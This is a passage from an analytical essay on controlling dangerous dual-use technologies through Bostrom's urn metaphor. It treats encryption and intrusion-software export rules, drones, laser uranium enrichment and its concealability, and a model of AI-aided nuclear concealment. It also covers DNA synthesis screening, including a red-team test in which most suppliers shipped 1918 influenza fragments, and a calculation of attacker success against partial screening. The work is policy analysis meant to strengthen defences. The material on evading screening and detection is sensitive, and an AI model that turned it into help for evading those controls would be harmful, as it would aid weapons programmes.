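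Missiles have killed a great many people in war, but nearly all their users were states or groups that a state had supplied, such as the Houthis in Yemen. For private groups, long-range missiles are a grey ball. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has mostly delayed states' missile programs.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the American government classed strong encryption as a munition. By the 1990s it generally let companies export encryption products only if they used short keys, typically 40 bits.

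At the 40-bit limit, a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer that tests a million per second will get through them all in less than two weeks. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would take the same computer about 10²⁵ years. But using the longer key takes almost no extra effort, so anyone who obtained the program had protection that no government could break by guessing the key.

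In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. It was easy to obtain and soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters published the code as a printed book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded the West's Cold War export controls, extended its list to strong encryption in 1998. But *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) recounts that the European Union abolished controls on trade between its members in 2000, and that the United States soon loosened its own rules for those countries and some other allies. Companies wanted to sell secure products abroad, and foreign competitors were already doing so. Wassenaar's list also leaves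 out software in the public domain, which includes most of what a determined buyer would need.

Sahoo and colleagues count encryption among the successes of export control, arguing that the rules slowed its spread to hostile states. They offer no evidence for this, and the history makes it hard to believe, except for specialised equipment.

The export controls on encryption also did some harm. In 2015 researchers discovered that an attacker could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak export-grade keys of the 1990s, which programmers had never removed.

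Encryption is a white-ball technology that governments mistakenly classed as grey. It protects nearly every bank transfer and password. Drug dealers also use it to hide their messages, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files, but no catastrophe has followed in any country that relaxed its controls.

### Intrusion software

Hacking tools are just as easy to copy, but the case for controlling them is stronger. During the Arab Spring of 2011, it emerged that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies, as Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts. In 2013 the Wassenaar states added "intrusion software" to their export control list. The intended targets were firms like FinFisher and Hacking Team, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*.

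The states defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections, and then either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. People who defend computers need software that does the same things, because they usually prove that a flaw is real by writing a program that exploits it. Ruohonen and Kimppa point out that much of the security industry could fall under the definition. The states exempted debuggers and copy-protection software, but they had no way to exempt software used for good purposes in a technical list.

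In May 2015 the US Department of Commerce proposed to apply the rule to products companies use to test their own networks, and to proprietary research on software flaws. Google called the proposal dangerously broad and vague, and security firms formed a coalition against it. The department withdrew the proposal in July. The United States then went back to the other Wassenaar states, and in 2017 they agreed to exempt people who report flaws or respond to attacks. CyberScoop quotes Katie Moussouris, a technical expert on the rewrite, as saying that such researchers would no longer need to worry about licences for sharing their tools abroad. The category is still on the list.

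In the worst leak, in April 2017, hackers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. A month later the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to infect more than 200,000 computers, including some in British hospitals. Requiring export licences could not have prevented this. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw that the tool exploited, so most of the victims were those who had not installed it.

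Commercial spyware, a light grey ball, is easier to control than a leaked exploit because the seller has to keep it working as phones change and can cut a customer off. Ordinary hacking tools are white balls, judged by what societies tolerate, but only because defenders fix the flaws quickly enough.

### Drones

The MTCR's half-tonne rule covered the largest armed drones, and for years the United States refused to sell them to most countries. China, which was not bound by the rule, sold armed drones to Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others. In 2020 the United States decided to treat slower drones as part of the more lenient category, partly because buyers it turned away were going to Chinese firms.

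Canada's end-use check on the camera in Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 drone came too late. Azerbaijan used the drone very effectively against Armenian forces in 2020, finding targets with the Canadian camera. Canada concluded that this use broke the assurances Turkey had given and cancelled the export permits in April 2021, after the war had ended. The manufacturer switched to a Turkish camera.

Small drones are much harder to control, because the same motors, batteries, cameras and radios go into toys, farm machinery and film equipment. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Since the 2021 coup, resistance groups in Myanmar have built their own armed drones from civilian parts. In Ukraine, both armies fly small drones that cost a few hundred dollars each and carry enough explosive to destroy a vehicle, and Ukraine makes millions of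 them. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) describes the tear gas grenade as dropped by a drone.

In April 2022 DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, suspended sales in both Russia and Ukraine, but both armies kept getting its products through resellers. China has since restricted exports of some drones and parts, which has raised prices and caused delays. Because Chinese factories make most of the components, these restrictions are one of the few remaining ways to limit access, but they give control to one government with its own interests in the war.

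Small armed drones come closest to a black ball among these technologies. Access controls have failed, and drones now cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine. However, most of those casualties are soldiers, and the attackers are mostly armies, which controls on private misuse would not stop. In countries at peace, attacks have been rare enough that almost anyone is still allowed to buy a quadcopter. Drones are a white ball in those countries for now, mainly because few people have wanted to kill with them.

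### Low demand or good control?

Low demand may also explain more of the other records. If few people want a weapon, or it isn't much use to them, harm will be low whether or not the controls work. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that after Aum's attack, several prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Roughly 25 years later, it had not happened. Controls may have prevented it, but it is equally possible that terrorists prefer guns and bombs, which are cheaper and more reliable.

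Looking at materials without access controls helps separate the explanations, and chlorine is the clearest case. It is poisonous and industry ships it in bulk, yet terrorists have seldom used it. Insurgents in Iraq added it to truck bombs in 2007, but the explosives killed most of the victims. If private groups show so little interest in a poison they can get, controls on sarin are probably only part of the reason they rarely use sarin.

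Low demand explains the behaviour of states less well. The Assad government clearly wanted chemical weapons, since it hid some from inspectors for a decade. Yet after it joined the convention, most of the attacks that investigators confirmed in Syria used chlorine, most likely because surrendering its declared stocks left the government with less sarin, and because chlorine was easier to replace and its use easier to deny. If so, the treaty made many of the attacks less deadly but did not stop them.

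For missiles, both explanations have some support. Many countries have no enemy that a ballistic missile would help against, so the MTCR doesn't explain their restraint. But Argentina wanted the Condor missile and had to give it up. Alberque and Wright attribute part of the recent demand to missiles becoming more accurate and harder to shoot down, so controlling them may now be harder than it was when missiles were of limited use and the MTCR seemed to work.

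Hundreds of millions of people wanted encryption and got it, so low demand cannot explain why the harm stayed tolerable. It stayed tolerable because misuse of encryption does limited damage and the benefits are large. Drones had little military value to small groups until batteries, cameras and radio links became good and cheap. Armed groups then adopted them within a few years. The absence of attacks before then was not evidence of how well the controls would hold.

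Access controls are effective only to the extent that they stop people who try to obtain a technology or would try if there were no controls. This is hard to measure because governments rarely publish the licences they refuse, and buyers who give up seldom say so.

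## Can a technology change colour after it is invented?

A technology's colour depends partly on which other technologies exist, so it can get darker or lighter long after the technology is invented. The colour of small drones, for example, changed once batteries and cameras became cheap.

Bostrom allows for a technology to change colour, because he describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In his "easy nukes" scenario, the vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the easy way to cause a nuclear explosion. It closes when people can afford protection that prevents unacceptable damage from the explosions, or when society loses the technology to cause them. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable, and he thinks protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

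If colour depends on how far control of access limits misuse, a technology can also change colour when that control changes. A grey ball turns black if its access controls stop working and nothing replaces them, and a black ball turns grey if somebody finds an unnoticed bottleneck where access can be controlled.

The simple urn leaves all this out, because each colour comes as a surprise and no ball affects another. Bostrom suggests giving the balls textures that correlate with their colours, so that people get clues before they pull one out. Strings or elastic bands could join some of the balls, so that pulling one drags others along. The urn is probably a long tube, since some technologies have to come before others. He also replaces the one careful hand with a crowd of prospectors reaching in for gold and glory, so one person's decision to leave a suspicious ball alone may only delay its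 removal.

### Laser enrichment

A grey technology can get darker if someone finds a cheaper way around the bottleneck that limits access, or if the authorities become worse at detecting people who try to get past it. Laser enrichment could darken nuclear weapons in both ways, by making weapons-grade uranium cheaper to produce and its production harder to detect.

Laser enrichment replaces centrifuges with light that affects uranium-235 slightly more than uranium-238, which makes the two easier to separate. The leading process, SILEX, comes from Australia, and the American company Global Laser Enrichment has the exclusive right to use it for uranium. SILEX's advertised advantages are smaller plants, less electricity and lower costs.

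NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* points out that the same advantages would help a state hide a plant. Satellites are less useful for finding a plant that looks like an ordinary warehouse and draws little power. Many of the components are also used in medicine, research and manufacturing, so export officials would find it harder to recognise a suspicious order. Nuclear safeguards work largely because enrichment is difficult and conspicuous, and lasers could make it easier to do and harder to detect.

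The best-known assessment is by Ryan Snyder. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Proliferation assessment of third generation laser uranium enrichment technology* (2016), he modelled a laser plant that could make enough uranium for at least one weapon a year and found that it might need less space, energy and technical skill than a comparable centrifuge plant. NTI adds that it could be smaller than a basketball court, whereas commercial centrifuge plants often cover tens of thousands of square metres. This contrast exaggerates the change, because a commercial plant produces far more than a bomb programme needs. Small centrifuge plants are already fairly easy to hide, as North Korea demonstrated at Yongbyon. Snyder's comparison is fairer because it assumes equal output, but he did not have the real design, which is secret. His results are therefore better evidence that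 people who can see the design should assess it formally than they are for any particular figure.

The danger may be smaller, however. According to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* (2013), laser processes may have features that make them unsuitable for producing weapons material on a large scale. Much of the equipment might also be custom-made, so ordering it would be a warning sign. A company official said in 2010 that the plants would have detectable signatures, but did not say what they were. The International Atomic Energy Agency described its own experience with laser enrichment as very limited.

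*SILEX*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that laser enrichment starts from the same uranium compound as centrifuges do, and that inspectors already monitor this compound. A secret plant would still need a supply of it. CSIS considers the technology well beyond terrorist groups and worries instead about states with advanced industries. Laser enrichment would therefore darken the ball mainly with respect to misuse by states.

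American regulators have avoided the question. In November 2010 the American Physical Society asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to require a proliferation assessment from anyone applying to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The Commission refused in 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *NRC Nixes Bid for Proliferation Reviews*. It had already licensed a laser enrichment plant in North Carolina in September 2012. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, the Commission saw its role in non-proliferation as overseeing how the company handled classified information, and left everything else to the executive branch, which ignored the issue. *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation* (Loehrke and Cochran, 2012) quotes an article by R. Scott Kemp, who warned shortly before the licence was granted that sensitive information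 would leak and more states would become interested.

Low uranium prices then stalled the project, but it has revived, and the company completed a large demonstration in 2025. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that the Commission had licensed a plant at Paducah, Kentucky, after a 16-month review. The licence allows up to six million units of enrichment work a year, more than all current American production. The plant would re-enrich depleted uranium left over from earlier operations and make reactor fuel of up to 8 per cent uranium-235, far below weapon grade. The company has not made its final investment decision. According to Lee (2026), in *The US Finally Has a New Uranium Enrichment Plant on the Way*, the plant will open in 2030 if all goes to plan.

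Bostrom uses laser uranium enrichment as an example of research that people should discourage. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear energy could make up for the danger, and thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder. An opinion piece described in UCI News' *Laser-based uranium enrichment risky* put the saving at no more than about $2 a month for an American household. Laser enrichment could also help the United States rely less on foreign suppliers, as its government wants. The country imports over 70 per cent of its enriched uranium.

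Maxwell Tabarrok objects in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, that companies such as General Electric and Hitachi would obey a ban but North Korea and Iran would not. He underestimates how much a secret programme can gain from a legitimate one, as Pakistan's did from the centrifuge designs that Khan took from Europe. Snyder observes in *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (Laser Focus World, 2016) that gaseous diffusion and centrifuges both spread to other countries, and he expects laser enrichment to do the same if a commercial plant succeeds. A working plant would prove that the method is practical and train people to run it.

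### Concealment against detection

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models the race between technologies that help a state hide a nuclear weapons programme and technologies that help others find it. The first group includes 3D printing, design software and AI that could substitute for scarce experts. The second includes satellites, sensors and software that searches trade records for suspicious purchases.

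Each group has a capability index, which starts at 20 for concealment and 50 for detection because detection now has the advantage. When the two are equal, a secret programme has a roughly even chance of being discovered. That chance never falls below 10 per cent, however far concealment exceeds detection.

Concealment follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits such as the supply of material. After *t* years it equals 120/(1 + 5e^(−*gt*)), where *g* sets the speed. Allison and Herzog tried three speeds, with doubling times of 36, 25 and 7 months, and called them Limited, Disruptive and Transformative AI. Detection improves in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme in 1991. Ordinary upgrades add 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. A "moonshot" programme adds 12, 10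 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and makes the detectors more discriminating.

Secret attempts begin at a rate of 0.05 a year, as if ten capable states each had a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of starting one. In the "opportunistic" version, the rate can rise to four times that once concealment is far ahead of detection. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected within ten years.

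| Growth of concealment | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, opportunistic states | Moonshot, opportunistic states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited AI | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

If we set opportunism aside, these results depend almost entirely on how long concealment stays ahead of detection. The odds of discovery fall steeply around the point where the indices are equal, so nearly every attempt before that point fails and about 90 per cent of later attempts succeed. Each year that concealment is ahead therefore adds about 0.045 undetected attempts. With ordinary detection, concealment moves ahead after about 6.3 years on the slowest path and 1.1 years on the fastest. The remaining 3.7 and 8.9 years give about 0.17 and 0.40 undetected attempts, which match the model's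 results.

The moonshot fails on the fastest path largely because of the numbers Allison and Herzog chose. All three upgrades together raise detection only to 82, while concealment can reach 120, so concealment eventually overtakes detection at any speed. Even on the slowest path, where the moonshot seems to remove nearly all the risk, their formula puts concealment ahead about four months after the ten years end, without further upgrades. They do not offer the model as a forecast, and they accept that AI might greatly improve detection too.

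Their more useful finding is that when concealment is growing quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than making it twice as large. The results also depend heavily on politics. If states respond to an opportunity by increasing their attempt rate sixfold rather than doubling it, the expected number of undetected attempts more than doubles. On the fastest path, Allison and Herzog therefore favour restricting the enabling technologies and giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

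### Differential technological development

Defences can lighten a technology's colour, as fire safety has done for matches and software patches have done for hacking tools. It helps if the defence arrives early, which is the idea behind Bostrom's principle of differential technological development. The principle is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise the risk of existential catastrophe, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or other technologies. For example, Bostrom would speed up systems that detect disease outbreaks or secret weapons programmes.

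The principle can work even if nobody can stop a technology for good. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide. Even if that is true, people can still influence the order in which those capabilities arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

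Sandbrink and colleagues later defined the principle more precisely, as using the relative timing of technologies so that one reduces the risk of another. Sandberg adopts this version, which requires people to say which risk a technology would reduce, and how, instead of labelling it good or bad. He distinguishes safety technologies, which modify the risky technology itself, from defensive technologies and substitutes. Carbon capture at a coal power station, for instance, is a safety technology because the station keeps running but emits less.

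He puts more hope in speeding up protection than in bans. In his historical examples, bans tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people wanted it, or when one authority could decide and enforce, and to fail when people could develop it cheaply in small places that were hard to monitor. Lasers could make uranium enrichment somewhat cheaper, smaller and harder to monitor, so a ban on laser enrichment would probably be most effective before the method has proved itself.

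It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which defends a country but might make it more willing to strike first. He also notes that in 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it could speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today. He concludes that independent people should keep re-evaluating such judgements. That seems right, but it also means that a funder may discover a mistake only after the technology exists.

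Tabarrok adds that governments may be too clumsy to apply the principle. A regulator who tries to block one black ball may also block other technologies, including the defence against it. For example, rules against biological weapons could also slow biosafety research. This is a good argument against broad restrictions but a weaker one against narrow ones. A ban on laser enrichment would delay cheaper reactor fuel, but it is hard to name a defence it would delay.

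Bostrom expects the principle mostly to buy time. If protection remains much harder to develop than the means of destruction, the vulnerability lasts and the principle cannot solve it.

### Would faster progress bring the antidote first?

Tabarrok argues that progress should instead be as wide and as fast as possible. He assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote and that a civilization with all possible technologies would be safe, so the danger comes only from the order in which technologies are invented. For example, cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could neutralise an engineered disease, and a richer society could afford more safety measures.

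The argument for width is that people who draw several balls at once may draw a black ball together with its antidote. Suppose the order is random. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. If they draw *k* balls at a time from an urn of *n*, the chance that the two come out together is (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), and the chance that the antidote comes no later than the black ball rises to ½ + (*k* − 1)/(2(*n* − 1)). With 100 balls, drawing ten at a time raises that chance from 50 to about 55 per cent, and drawing 50 raises it to about 75. So the effect is small unless progress becomes enormously wider. The order is probably not random, though, because people seldom design a defence against a weapon nobody has thought of.

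The argument for speed is stronger. If the antidote comes after the black ball, faster progress shortens the wait for it, which helps a civilization that faces some risk every year until then.

In a related proposal, drawing a white ball lightens some of the balls still in the urn. For example, a century of medical advances has made a future engineered disease less dangerous than it would have been in 1900. If so, continuing to draw does not make disaster inevitable. But the proposal supports choosing the white balls that lighten the others most, which is closer to differential development than to drawing as fast as possible.

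The main objection to Tabarrok is that a defence has to be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker may need to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, whereas a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time. If everyone on Earth learned every possible technology tomorrow, some attackers could act within days, but factories would need months or years to make enough vaccines, filters and detectors. But far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, so the defence would have much more money and labour.

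Suppose an antidote takes ten years to discover after the danger appears, and another ten to manufacture and distribute. Doubling the pace of discovery would shorten the gap from 20 years to 15, because manufacture and distribution would still take ten. New dangers would also appear twice as often, so at any moment there would be 50% more dangers without a working defence. Total exposure over a fixed list of dangers would still fall by a quarter, which is a point in Tabarrok's favour. But institutions would have to cope with more dangers at once, and if new dangers never stopped appearing, faster progress would make each year riskier without bringing safety any closer.

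One could define an antidote as a defence cheap and powerful enough to neutralise the danger as soon as both exist. Discovering both at once is then safe by definition, but it is much less obvious that every black ball has an antidote. Tabarrok thinks it almost certain that every one does, because he estimates that there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones. But the number of white balls is weak evidence, since none of the millions of useful inventions that have appeared since 1945 can protect a city from a nuclear explosion.

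### When both sides invest more

A defence may become more or less effective as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied this with simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, growing investment favoured the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high. They call this "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

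A simplified software example shows why a technology can change colour. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently with equal skill. Defenders fix whatever they find, so attackers need a flaw that the defenders have missed.

| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance that attackers have at least one usable flaw |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 61% |
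| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | Under 10% |

At first, more searching for flaws helps the attackers, because they find more flaws and the defenders still miss many of them. Later, the defenders find almost all the flaws, leaving little to exploit. Similarly, an invader can get through a gap in a long border guarded by a small army, but a large enough army can cover the whole border.

A technology that follows this pattern gets darker before it gets lighter. If a new tool makes searching for flaws much easier, an early rise in successful attacks would not show that attackers will keep the advantage. But the technology gets lighter only if defenders keep investing through the worst period and users install the fixes, which most of WannaCry's victims had not done. The example also assumes a fixed number of flaws. Programmers keep adding flaws as they write new code, so defenders may never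 reach the bottom row of the table.

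## Can access to dangerous biotechnology be controlled?

Protection against a new disease takes far longer to reach people than a software patch does. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Until defences can reach people much faster, safety depends largely on keeping the means of making a pandemic away from anyone who would start one.

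The methods that worked for nuclear weapons do not transfer well to biotechnology. Microbes multiply, so an inspector learns much less from counting vials than from weighing uranium. A bomb programme needs rare industrial plants, but universities, hospitals, breweries and drug companies own much of the equipment for growing microbes. Biotechnology has many civil uses, and an experiment that shows how a virus could become more dangerous may also help someone design a vaccine against it. Some of what an attacker needs is information. Anyone can download the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, which is only about 30,000 letters long.

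The Biological Weapons Convention is also a weaker treaty, because it has no inspection system. Nearly every state has joined the convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans developing, making or stockpiling biological agents without a peaceful justification. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. The first objection has some force, because a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant, and its staff could destroy a culture before inspectors arrived. The convention requires each member to stop people on its territory from making such weapons, so controls on private users are national and vary a great deal.

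### Licensed laboratories and vetted staff

The oldest of these controls apply to the organisms themselves. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, transfer or use a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the programme jointly, and everyone with access to a listed agent must submit fingerprints and have their application reviewed by the FBI. The rules are legally binding on both private and public laboratories.

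Licensing rules work best against outsiders who want to get a listed microbe from a legitimate laboratory. They work less well against insiders, as the 2001 anthrax attacks suggest, since the FBI's suspect was an anthrax researcher. Licensing also cannot control agents that occur in nature, or laboratories that operate without a licence until somebody finds them. Federal agents recently discovered an unlicensed laboratory near Las Vegas, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. American border officers can seize suspect biological material, but Atanda (2026) notes in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* that they lack standard protocols for identifying it.

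The list also draws an awkward line between organisms and DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that the rules cover genetic material that can directly produce an infectious listed virus. When a federal advisory board reviewed the rules in 2006, they did not cover the genomes of listed viruses that took a lot of laboratory work to reconstruct. A separate statute makes it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation. For most other viruses, control now depends on the companies that make DNA.

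### DNA synthesis as a screened service

A biologist who needs a gene usually sends the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it. Ordering DNA has become very cheap. Building the poliovirus genome from scratch cost microbiologists $300,000 in 2002, and IFP estimates that the equivalent material costs under $1,000 today.

IFP's essay, whose authors work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, argues that synthetic DNA is the best available bottleneck in biology. With research partners, they compared it with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Synthetic DNA came out ahead partly because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it. Suppliers can also learn from a DNA order who the customer is and what the customer wants to make, whereas they learn almost nothing from an order for pipettes. Finally, gene-length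 DNA is difficult to make well, so only about 200 companies sell it, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States.

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, count more than 700 known suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. The total probably includes companies that sell only short pieces, and some suppliers may screen without advertising it. Even so, controlling access through 700 companies is much harder than controlling it through the enrichment plants of 14 states.

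To screen an order, a supplier of synthetic DNA uses software to compare it with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The software is cheap or free. According to a study that IFP cites, checking a customer costs about $14 if a person does it and a little over $1 with help from AI. By comparison, a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. Many of the larger suppliers have screened voluntarily since the late 2000s and formed a trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, to agree on common standards.

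### The supplier test

The voluntary system showed early signs of weakness. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* recounts how a journalist from *The Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA sent to a private address in 2006. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a more systematic test. In *Testimony of Professor Kevin M. Esvelt* (2024), he told a US Senate committee that his team had, with the FBI's approval, ordered DNA fragments from 38 suppliers. The fragments were of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. The customer used a pseudonym, had no connection with influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments.

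Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers shipped DNA, together sending enough to make the 1918 influenza virus three times over. Trade group membership made little difference. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), an opinion piece, reports that 12 of the 13 members tested shipped fragments and that only one company recognised a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. The results reflect practice in October 2023, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*.

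Neither the researchers nor the companies broke any law, because the select agent list includes the 1918 virus but not the fragments. Esvelt only partly blamed the suppliers, who had nobody to tell them which researchers and projects were legitimate. Their trade group had already asked Congress to regulate the industry. One likely reason is that a company that screens carefully has costs that its less careful competitors avoid.

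IFP says that a 2025 study with similar findings drew heated debate over its methods, but that several unpublished studies, carried out with industry and government, also found screening inadequate. The IFP writers worked on one of those unpublished studies, so they are not neutral. They also report that in 2025 a supplier sent a short fragment of Ebola virus DNA to their shared office without asking questions. The evidence that screening was poor seems solid, but it only concerns getting DNA, and an attacker would still have to turn the DNA into a virus.

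### What has changed since

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy on synthesis screening, replacing a 2024 framework under which suppliers mostly certified their own compliance. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. To be approved, a supplier must screen every order above a minimum length, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

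According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening systems, while the health department and the Department of Agriculture will jointly keep the list of approved suppliers. The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and NIST's part depends on money that Congress may not provide. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the policy, 王 (2026) quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that the funding is secure.

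Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The gap matters more than that figure suggests, because terrorists are unlikely to have federal funding. The policy will therefore reduce misuse mainly if suppliers find it simpler to screen all their customers than to run two systems. There is some evidence that they might. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world market, and that rules for the American market could plausibly affect about half of all orders.

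Bills in both houses of Congress would extend mandatory screening to the whole American market. Large American suppliers have endorsed such legislation, as did the scientists, technologists and former officials who signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in June. Mehta and Hopkins found few rules in force elsewhere.

| Place | Rule | Binding in 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and customers, published in 2024 | No |
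| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue | Not yet; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Bill to require screening | No; stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms |
| China and India | None, though some large Chinese suppliers belong to the trade group | No |

### How much would good screening achieve?

IFP also modelled an attacker who tries to buy DNA when only some suppliers screen. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 per cent achieved almost nothing, and the benefits grew quickly only above 50 or 60 per cent. IFP is aiming for 80 per cent by 2030.

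A simpler calculation shows why partial screening does so little. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen, *e* the share of dangerous orders that screening catches, and *r* the chance that a refusal leads the police to stop the attacker. If the attacker picks suppliers at random, an order goes through with probability 1 − *ce*. If the attacker keeps trying until an order goes through or the police stop them, they eventually succeed with probability (1 − *ce*)/(1 − *ce*(1 − *r*)). If screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders and half of all refusals end with an arrest, the attacker has about a 71 per cent chance of success when half of suppliers screen, and about an 18 per cent chance when all of them do.

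| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

If nobody reports refused orders, *r* is zero and a patient attacker succeeds in every row. Reporting is therefore at least as important as refusing, and is one of the more valuable parts of the new American policy. But even in the bottom row, the number of successful attackers falls by less than a factor of six, whereas in the earlier arithmetic, making the next level of harm safe took roughly a tenfold cut in access.

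This leaves out people who never place an order because they expect to be caught. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where LoJack was introduced, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones did. It is unclear how far the comparison holds, because someone willing to die in an attack has little fear of prison but may still fear being stopped beforehand.

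Screening may also become less effective. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which has put a lot into screening. They say that new laboratory techniques and AI agents have already forced changes to its strategy, and that screening could prove less robust than they had hoped. In the Chinese report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that synthesis is only one route to a dangerous pathogen; someone who already has a live one does not need to order its genome.

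### Desktop synthesizers

Benchtop synthesizers are machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequence or can refuse the job.

The new American policy will address this by requiring that machines bought by grant recipients reject any job a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. This is much stricter than the 2024 framework, which covered only the sale. But it has the same gap for private buyers and, as Gronvall points out, does not apply to machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or take them in exchange but does not require it.

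There are still few such machines, and most cannot yet replace a commercial supplier. IFP expects them to spread and to make longer sequences, and argues that building in controls now would be far easier than refitting thousands of machines later. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on securing them. A small effort now may make more difference here than at any other point where access to biotechnology can be controlled.

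### Pathogen data

Federal researchers published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and nobody can now withdraw it. Esvelt told the Senate that he would have been considerably more confident in the decision to publish if an independent board had made it. He wants such a board to judge in advance when publishing a genome or an experimental result would do irreparable harm. He worries more about research that identifies which natural viruses could cause a pandemic, because everyone who already has the skill to build a virus could learn from it, all at once, which one to build.

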